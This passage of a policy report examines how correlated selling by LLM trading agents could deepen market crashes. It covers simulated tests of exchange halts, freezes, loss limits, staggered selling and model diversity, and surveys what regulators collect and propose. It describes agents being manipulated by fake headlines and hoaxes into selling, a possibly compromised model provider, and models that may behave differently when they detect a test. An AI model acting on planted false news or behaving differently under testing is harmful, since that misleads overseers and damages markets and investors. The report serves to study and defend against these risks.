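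Tail losses tended to be lower in economies where agents' views were more alike. This is probably due to the assumed square-root price impact, under which additional orders move a share's price less when agents are already buying or selling it heavily. Crowding in single shares therefore reduces the effect of a later general sale. When Kohli assumed proportional impact in a separate experiment, this benefit was too small to distinguish from zero.

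### How far to trust the index

Kohli tested the index only inside his own model. The formula and the simulated market use the same law of price impact, which gives the index an advantage it might not have on a real exchange. The 80 test economies were new to the forecasting formula, but they followed the same rules as the other 160. Kohli says the conversion into basis points needs re-estimating once data on real agents' orders exist.

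The average error is also large, at 39 basis points, or nearly half the typical tail loss of 87, so the index is better at ranking markets by risk than at predicting the size of a fall.

κ added nothing to the forecasts, because the square-root rule kept feedback weak in almost every economy. In a real crash, feedback could be the most important term, and this test can't show whether the index would capture it. Both slopes would also be hard to estimate on real data. Bad news can make agents sell and prices fall on the same day, which would make the agents' impact look larger than it is. Agents that react within minutes would finish selling before the next day's data recorded their response.

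The index covers the whole market, so it misses agents that sell one share to buy another. Kohli suggests calculating similar sums for individual shares.

### Adding up orders without sharing customer data

Brokers compete and have to protect their customers' privacy, so they are unlikely to hand over every account's trades. The index doesn't need those records, because it calculates volatility from public prices and its only data on the agents is one daily total.

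Brokers can calculate that total without revealing their own figures through a method called secure aggregation. Suppose agents at broker A sold a net 40 shares, agents at B bought 10, and agents at C sold 20. Each pair of brokers agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 73 for A and B, 28 for A and C, and 15 for B and C, the brokers report

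A: −40 + 73 + 28 = 61
B: 10 − 73 + 15 = −48
C: −20 − 28 − 15 = −63.

The reports add up to −50, the correct total, and none of them reveals a broker's own number.

Kohli would also add a little random noise, so that nobody could work out whether a particular customer had traded. With 100,000 customers and the strictest privacy setting he tried, the noise typically changed the estimated effective number by only 0.2%. The noise needed to hide one person doesn't grow with the number of customers, while the combined orders of agents that trade alike do.

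This protects privacy as long as the brokers follow the method and don't collude. They would also need to agree on which orders to count. Orders from an agent that trades from its own account are easy to identify, but orders a fund manager places on a chatbot's advice are not.

### Why testing agents one at a time isn't enough

An agent that sells its whole holding after a 5% fall in price would pass any sensible test of a single agent, because it follows its customer's instructions, limits the loss and places an order too small to move the price. The danger arises when many agents follow the same rule.

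A single-agent test can also give the same result in a safe market and a dangerous one. In the earlier example of a false rumour, a tester who examined any one investor would find a 30% chance of selling, whether the investors judged the rumour independently or all made the same judgement.

Ren and colleagues describe a similar failure in simulated lending, where each agent passed a fairness check individually but together the agents disadvantaged one group. Reading the agents' reasoning isn't a reliable substitute for observing how they behave together. Ren and colleagues cite a study of pricing agents in which even the model whose explanations best matched its behaviour kept prices above the competitive level.

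A population-level test would use a sample of agents set up as customers use them, with the same models, instructions, holdings and loss limits, and sampled in proportion to the money they manage. The tester would expose them all to the same shock, such as a 5% fall with no news or a false report about a large company, and record how many sell and how quickly. Repeating this over many shocks would show how much the proportion of sellers varies. For 100 independent agents that each have a 30% chance of selling, the proportion should usually stay between about 20% and 40%. Frequent jumps to 90% would be a warning, at least when the report was false, but if the news was true, most agents may have been right to sell.

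The tester would then run the agents together in a simulated market where their sales lower the price, and let them respond to the new price. Comparing the final price fall with the original shock would give a direct estimate of the loop gain.

The result of testing trading agents depends on how many buyers the tester puts in the market, which was one of the most important assumptions in Wang and Saxena's simulation. Models may also behave differently if they detect a test. Results could go out of date when a provider updates its model or when customers change their agents' instructions, which they can do at any time.

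### What authorities collect now

Supervisors are a long way from having this information. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 and published the findings in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). Replies came from 28 authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation.

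Most supervisors collect data on how financial firms use AI, usually through voluntary surveys. Fewer than half do so every year, and none does so more often. Only a few collect data on whether AI makes firms trade alike, and some of those ask firms to rank herding against other AI risks. A firm has little basis for such a ranking, since it can't see its competitors' agents.

The FSB says direct indicators, such as measures of how AI models interact or stress test results, are not currently available. It suggests substitutes, including the number of firms that use each popular model, how much autonomy models have in important markets, and statistical links between AI adoption and price movements. The number of firms using each model measures a form of provider concentration, which had no predictive power in Kohli's test. The statistical links could be more informative, but supervisors would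 have to separate the effect of AI from everything else that moves prices.

The surveys are also hard to compare because authorities define AI differently. When firms modify a model they bought, some report it as a third-party model and others as their own. Financial regulators often have no authority over AI companies. The FSB also found that authorities have trouble judging how critical an AI service is to a firm's operations.

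Britain has some of the best public data. According to the FSB, a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that the three most-used model providers made up 44% of those that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. The survey runs only every two years, so it could miss growth as fast as that of Robinhood's agentic accounts.

The Bank of England is also working on something closer to a population-level test. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, deputy governor Breeden (2026) said the Bank was developing simulations with foreign counterparts to learn when AI trading agents might herd and worsen a market shock. The committee had asked for AI-specific stress tests. Much of the other work she listed covers different risks, such as cyberattacks and a fall in the prices of AI companies.

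International guidance is mostly about individual firms. *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026) describes 12 proposed practices that cover firms' governance of AI and each stage of its development and use. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that the FSB has since finalised them. A firm could follow all of them without learning that its competitors' agents would sell when its own did.

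In their November 2026 survey, Ren and colleagues found no study of live agent trading that had used the Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny herding measure or the correlation of agents' positions. They suggest starting with public contests whose trades anyone can verify on a blockchain. That would be inexpensive, but a contest between six models is too small to give a reliable result. A large broker's records would give a more reliable one.

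## Which safeguards work: trading halts, loss limits, staggered selling and model diversity

Supervisors may need years to measure how similarly AI agents trade, but brokers and exchanges can limit the damage from correlated selling before then. They can pause a market, stop an agent that is losing money, slow its sales, or encourage customers to use different models. Most of the evidence on these safeguards comes from two simulations. Wang and Saxena simulated an hour of trading in one stock, and Kohli simulated AI advisers managing portfolios of 20 shares over several years.

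### How exchanges pause trading

US exchanges can halt the whole market or a single share. Except late in the day, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below its previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Market-wide halts occurred four times in March 2020.

After the 2010 flash crash, exchanges adopted price bands for single shares, known as Limit Up-Limit Down. A large company's share normally can't trade more than 5% above or below its average price over the previous five minutes, and smaller companies' shares have wider bands. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

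A trading pause gives buyers time to find out whether a low price is justified. The firms that stopped buying during the 2010 flash crash lacked that time, and E-mini futures began to recover right after a five-second pause.

Market-wide halts are triggered only by very large falls. In Kohli's main simulations, the advisers' selling added a percent or two to the worst five-day falls, far too little to trigger a 7% halt by itself. Even in a much harsher version, with proportional price impact and a risk rule for every client, the halt took effect on only 0.32% of days.

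### Why the pause missed a simulated crash

Wang and Saxena tested the single-share pause with large sales and with a fake headline, an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time they saw the headline, GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and nearly all the sales covered the whole holding. Without agents, the headline lowered the simulated price by 0.1%. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the price fell at least 5% in 92% of runs, and with 300 it fell that much in every run.

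The exchange pause didn't start in any of the 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still fell 8.2% and the agents' investors lost 4.8% of their holdings.

The pause failed because the band moves with the price. If a share falls steadily from 100 to 92 over four minutes, its average over the last five minutes is 96.8. The bottom of the band is 5% below that, at 91.96, so the price never reaches it. If the share fell just as far in one minute, it would hit the band after about 40 seconds, at roughly 94.7. The simulated agents each made a decision once every four minutes, so their orders arrived too slowly to trigger the pause but still faster than buyers could absorb them.

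The pause worked better against the larger outside sale. It started about twice per run and limited the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents to 12.9%, from 17.3% without it. Part of this improvement may come from the simulation's rule that the outside seller also stops during a pause.

### Freezes and loss limits outside the model

Wang and Saxena also tested controls that don't depend on the LLM's decisions. An automatic freeze blocks agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price drops in one minute by more than three times its typical one-minute move in a calm market. A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position, and also caps its holding at 300 shares. The limit uses the broker's prices, so false text can't affect it. A source check lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

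The table shows the average deepest price fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Safeguard | Fake headline | Smaller sale | Larger sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
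| Freeze and loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze worked best because it reacted to a much smaller fall than the exchange pause did. It also blocked only the agents, so the value traders kept buying. When Wang and Saxena varied the market and the agents in 15 ways, the freeze and loss limit together kept every fall within about one percentage point of the fall without agents.

One drawback of the freeze is false alarms. In an hour without any shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, because the agents' own trades moved the price. Raising the threshold from three typical moves to five cut these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. Real shares would trigger false alarms too. If one-minute price moves followed a normal distribution, a share would fall by more than three typical moves about once every two trading days, and large moves are more common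 in real prices.

A larger risk is that a freeze blocks purchases as well as sales. This does little harm in the simulation, where value traders who aren't agents do nearly all the buying. If agents came to do much of the buying in a real market, freezing them all could remove liquidity just when sellers needed it, much as the firms' own limits did in 2010.

### A loss limit should stop the agent from selling

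In Wang and Saxena's market, stop-loss orders sold automatically after a 3% loss. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits, so the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. The freeze didn't help because stop-loss orders bypassed it, and the larger sale led to a collapse in all 150 runs.

The loss limit in the table uses the same 3% threshold but has the opposite effect, because an agent that reaches it keeps its shares and stops trading. After a headline, the price still fell at least 5% in 6% of runs, because many agents sold before they had lost any money.

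The freeze and loss limit could leave customers holding a falling share. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the share's true value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price another 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who held the share. With the freeze and loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

That result depends on value traders knowing the new value at once. If the news got worse over several weeks, a customer whose agent had stopped trading could lose far more than 3%. The broker would therefore need to alert the customer and make it easy to sell by hand.

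### Can agents spot false news themselves?

A source check that always works removes the danger from a false headline. When the check failed for a random half of 400 agents, the price still crashed in 88% of runs. The check also has no effect when agents respond to falling prices, as the table shows.

Wang and Saxena also showed the models four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. One was a fake press release in 2000 that cut the technology company Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. All three models sold all their shares every time they received a version of it. Two of the other hoaxes were a tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013 and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about these two, usually because the news was unconfirmed.

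Gemini seems to have been cautious because it recognised the 2013 hack. When the hacked tweet named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and many of its answers mentioned the hack or called the tweet a hoax. When the tweet said "the President" instead, Gemini sold in 96% of cases. Recognising an old hoax is therefore weak evidence that a model will spot a new one. Checking a story's source wouldn't be enough either, since these hoaxes came through a wire service, a hacked news account and fake verified accounts.

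### Rules that already bind automated traders

Conventional trading programs must already have some of these controls. Wang and Saxena cite SEC Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The European Union's rules for algorithmic traders (RTS 6) require checks before each order and a kill function that can cancel any or all unexecuted orders.

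Of the 15 published designs for LLM trading agents that Wang and Saxena reviewed, seven have public code, and none of the seven enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. The seven also lack code for sending orders to a broker, so anyone who connects one to a real account has to add that code. The broker's own checks would still apply.

Those checks mostly catch orders that are too large for one customer. They wouldn't stop thousands of customers' agents from each selling 300 shares that the customers own, because every order would be valid. A kill function could cancel the orders, but someone would have to notice the pattern and act within minutes. An automatic freeze wouldn't need a person to do this, and a broker could add one under existing rules.

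### Varying risk rules and slowing sales

In Kohli's market, large falls develop over days and come mainly from rules that cut clients' holdings when volatility rises or losses mount. He tested three ways to spread these sales out over time.

The simplest safeguard is to vary the rules across clients. Suppose a rule halves a client's holdings when volatility reaches a set level. A rise from 19% to 21% triggers the rule for every client if all the levels are 20%, but for only a tenth of them if the levels are spread evenly between 10% and 30%. Kohli varied the volatility targets, the loss thresholds and how much past data each client's risk model uses.

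An adviser can also spread each trade over several days. The third safeguard caps the agents' combined trading at 10% of normal daily volume once their orders exceed 20%.

The table shows how each change affected the five-day tail loss and clients. The client measure is the guaranteed yearly return they would find as attractive as their risky return after trading costs.

| Change | Tail loss | Effect on clients (basis points a year) |
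|---|---|---|
| Vary the risk rules | −52% | −2 |
| Spread trades over 5 days | −24% | +40 |
| Spread trades over 10 days | −36% | +54 |
| Cap combined trading | −35% | 0 |
| All three, with trades over 5 days | −63% | +36 |
| Ten equal model providers | +0.2% | +3 |
| Opinions tailored more to each client | +6% | +41 |
| Random noise in each adviser's opinions | +12% | −226 |

Most of the combined benefit comes from varying the rules. The cap restricted trading on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with the other two safeguards.

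Adding random noise to make advisers disagree harmed clients. It made advisers replace their portfolios about 11 times a year instead of once, and the trading costs were a large part of the harm. The noise also didn't change the risk rules, which cause most of the market-wide selling.

Kohli repeated the combined test under 14 other assumptions, and the tail loss fell by 59% to 70% each time. The effect on clients ranged from −103 to +273 basis points, and none of these effects was distinguishable from zero. The safeguards therefore seem to cost clients little on average, but there is no good evidence that clients gain from them.

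### Which remedy suits which rule

Kohli also ran markets in which every client had the same type of rule. When all of them had volatility targets, varying the rules cut the tail loss by 65%, and spreading trades over five days cut it by 19%. Spreading trades helped less because every client sees the same volatility in public prices, and slower selling doesn't change that signal much.

The result reversed when all clients had rules that halved their holdings after a 15% loss. Spreading trades cut the tail loss by 34%, while varying the rules cut it by 8%, which is within the margin of error. Clients with loss rules already sell at different times because they have different percentages of their money in shares. A client with 90% in shares loses 15% when shares fall by about 17%, while a client with 60% reaches that loss after a 25% fall.

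These results suggest that a broker should vary its customers' volatility rules and slow down sales triggered by losses.

### Limits of staggered selling

Staggering sales lets a market absorb more agents, but enough agents can still crash it. In Wang and Saxena's market, 200 DeepSeek agents caused a crash in about 90% of runs when they sold everything at once after the fake headline. They never caused one when they split their sales into four orders. With 400 agents, every run crashed either way. Giving the agents different decision speeds, from one to ten minutes, cut the crash rate for 400 agents to 13%, but 600 agents still crashed the market in 97% of runs. A broker would need to slow sales further as the number of agents grew.

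Some of the 36% reduction Kohli finds from very slow selling could be the same fall spread over a longer period, because a ten-day sale doesn't fit into the five-day measurement window. Spreading out the fall is still useful because it gives buyers more time to respond.

Slow selling is also predictable. In 1987, other traders worked out how much portfolio insurers still had to sell and sold first. Kohli acknowledges that his model has no traders who anticipate the advisers' orders. Such traders could make falls worse by selling first, or reduce them by standing ready to buy.

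Firms may also be reluctant to adopt a safeguard before their rivals do. Kohli compares a market where every adviser uses a safeguard with one where none does. A broker that spread its customers' sales over five days while its rivals sold at once would leave its own customers with the lowest prices. Each broker could therefore prefer to sell at once even if all would do better selling slowly, which is a reason for a common rule.

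A cap on combined trading also needs data from many brokers. The privacy noise described earlier hardly affects the cap when a million clients contribute. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on 23 more days out of every 100 and shrank the cap's reduction in tail losses from 41% to 24%.

The strongest evidence for the safeguards comes from Kohli's replay of the 2020 crash. With a 10% share of the market, the advisers deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points without safeguards and by 2.5 points with all three. The safeguards clearly helped, but the second figure has a margin of error of 2.6 points, so the advisers could still have deepened the fall by anywhere from zero to about five points.

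### More providers help when one of them fails

A customer's agent may depend on a model that suddenly misreads the news or that an attacker has compromised. In Kohli's test of such an error, described earlier, prices fell by only 19 basis points when the error occurred at one of ten equal providers, compared with 105 when it occurred at a provider that served 80% of agents.

Having more providers also means more chances of failure. If ten equal providers each fail once, the falls add up to 190 basis points, more than a single failure of the dominant provider causes. But a market can usually recover from ten separate small falls more easily than from one large one, so the trade-off is worthwhile.

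Having more providers gave no protection when every provider made the same error, but the three safeguards on selling cut the fall from 122 basis points to 64. Shared errors may become more common, because the strongest models tend to make more similar mistakes than weaker ones do.

### Should regulators require different models?

Kohli found that using more providers changed the tail loss by 0.2%, but the design of his simulation made a small change likely. The provider affects only an adviser's opinions about shares, and the rules that cause market-wide selling are the same whichever model a client uses. The result is therefore weaker evidence against a diversity requirement than it seems.

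In Wang and Saxena's market, the model itself decides whether to sell when prices fall, so the choice of model matters much more. After the larger sale, a market split equally among the three models' agents fell by 12.8%, close to the average for the single-model markets, which fell by between 9.2% (Luna) and 17.3% (DeepSeek). A rule requiring this mixture would make the market safer if customers had been using DeepSeek, but more fragile if they had been using Luna. The mixture did not protect the market from the fake headline, which still caused a crash in 92% of runs with 200 agents, because all three models sell on bad news.

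Mixing models can also cause problems. In the forecasting experiment, a mixture of six models formed bubbles in about half of its runs. A diversity requirement might force some customers to use a worse model.

Giving agents different instructions can do more to prevent crashes than using different models. Either kind of diversity only helps if some of the agents are willing to hold or buy. Wang and Saxena gave agents one of five investor personalities, such as a buy-and-hold saver, a value investor or a day trader. With 200 DeepSeek agents, crashes after the fake headline fell from about 92% of runs to 4%, because the savers and value investors held on to their shares. But the momentum traders caused crashes among Luna agents, which had never before sold because of falling prices alone. When 400 of them had these personalities, the smaller sale led to a crash in every run.

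Qiu and Han make the best theoretical case for keeping models different. They assume that firms slowly adopt the same basic technology for interpreting market data while continuing to adjust their own forecasts. Their agents can therefore look diverse until a crisis reveals the similarity, when it would be too late to build different systems.

If they are right, a supervisor would need to compare how models respond to extreme conditions instead of counting providers. Qiu and Han note that past market data contains few such conditions, and suggest that researchers could construct them. Testing models this way would cost much less than requiring firms to use different ones.

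Kohli recommends more model diversity to reduce crowding in single shares, but his own results barely support this. Having ten equal providers changed extreme moves in single shares by between −3% and +1%, well within the margin of error. Tailoring opinions to each client worked better. This reduced the extreme moves of individual shares relative to the market by 15% when advisers acted strongly on their opinions, but also raised the market-wide tail loss by 17%.

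Overall, the evidence supports encouraging several providers as insurance against one of them failing, but not relying on more providers to prevent a market-wide crash.

### What authorities have proposed

The Bank of England has discussed halts for AI agents more openly than most authorities, but it hasn't proposed a rule. In April 2026, the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's claim that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

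Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026), in her speech *Agents of change*, raised the idea of guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question for the Bank's simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. The simulations could also explore whether agents' goals should include public policy objectives.

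Breeden's wording doesn't cover agents that deepen a crash while doing exactly what their customers want, as can happen in both simulations described here. A halt triggered only by a faulty model might never start in such a crash. A trigger based on prices or on agents' combined orders would avoid this problem. Stopping only the agents would also require a reliable way to identify their orders.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has become more worried. In October 2025 he told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. If the Bank found a problem, it would tend to raise it first with the firms involved and then with regulators.

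Thirteen months later, on 11 November 2026, Hall gave a speech called "Principals and Agents" (Bank of England, *Speeches*). He warned that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The collusion experiments with reinforcement-learning programs give some support to the first concern, and the crash simulations to the second.

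According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee met a week after the speech and judged that important financial functions still make limited use of AI agents. It wanted safeguards to develop as agents gain more authority, and recognised that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even when each agent works as intended.

The headline judgements in the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) warn that recent incidents show how hard it is to control agents, both alone and in groups, and that firms increasingly depend on the same technology providers. They don't propose trading halts for agents.

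According to the same record, leveraged exchange-traded funds, which use borrowing or similar methods to multiply an index's daily returns, amplified recent falls in South Korean shares. Suppose such a fund has $100 of investors' money and aims for twice the index's daily return, so it holds $200 of shares. If shares fall 10%, the holding is worth $180 and the investors' money $80. The fund now needs only $160 of shares, so it sells $20 worth into a falling market. Every fund of this type sells on the same day, without needing an AI model to do it. This supports Kohli's view that regulators should pay attention to shared selling rules as well as shared models.

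American legislators have so far asked questions about trading agents, including 13 that House Democrats sent to the SEC in June 2026. The SEC's answers could show whether brokers already limit agents' combined selling, which the SEC's existing rule on credit and capital limits doesn't require them to do.

British authorities have some time to choose safeguards for financial firms, because few firms use agents with broad autonomy. Business Quarter reports that in an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of firms used agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover the firms' own agents, so they give little information about the agents that customers connect to their brokerage accounts themselves.
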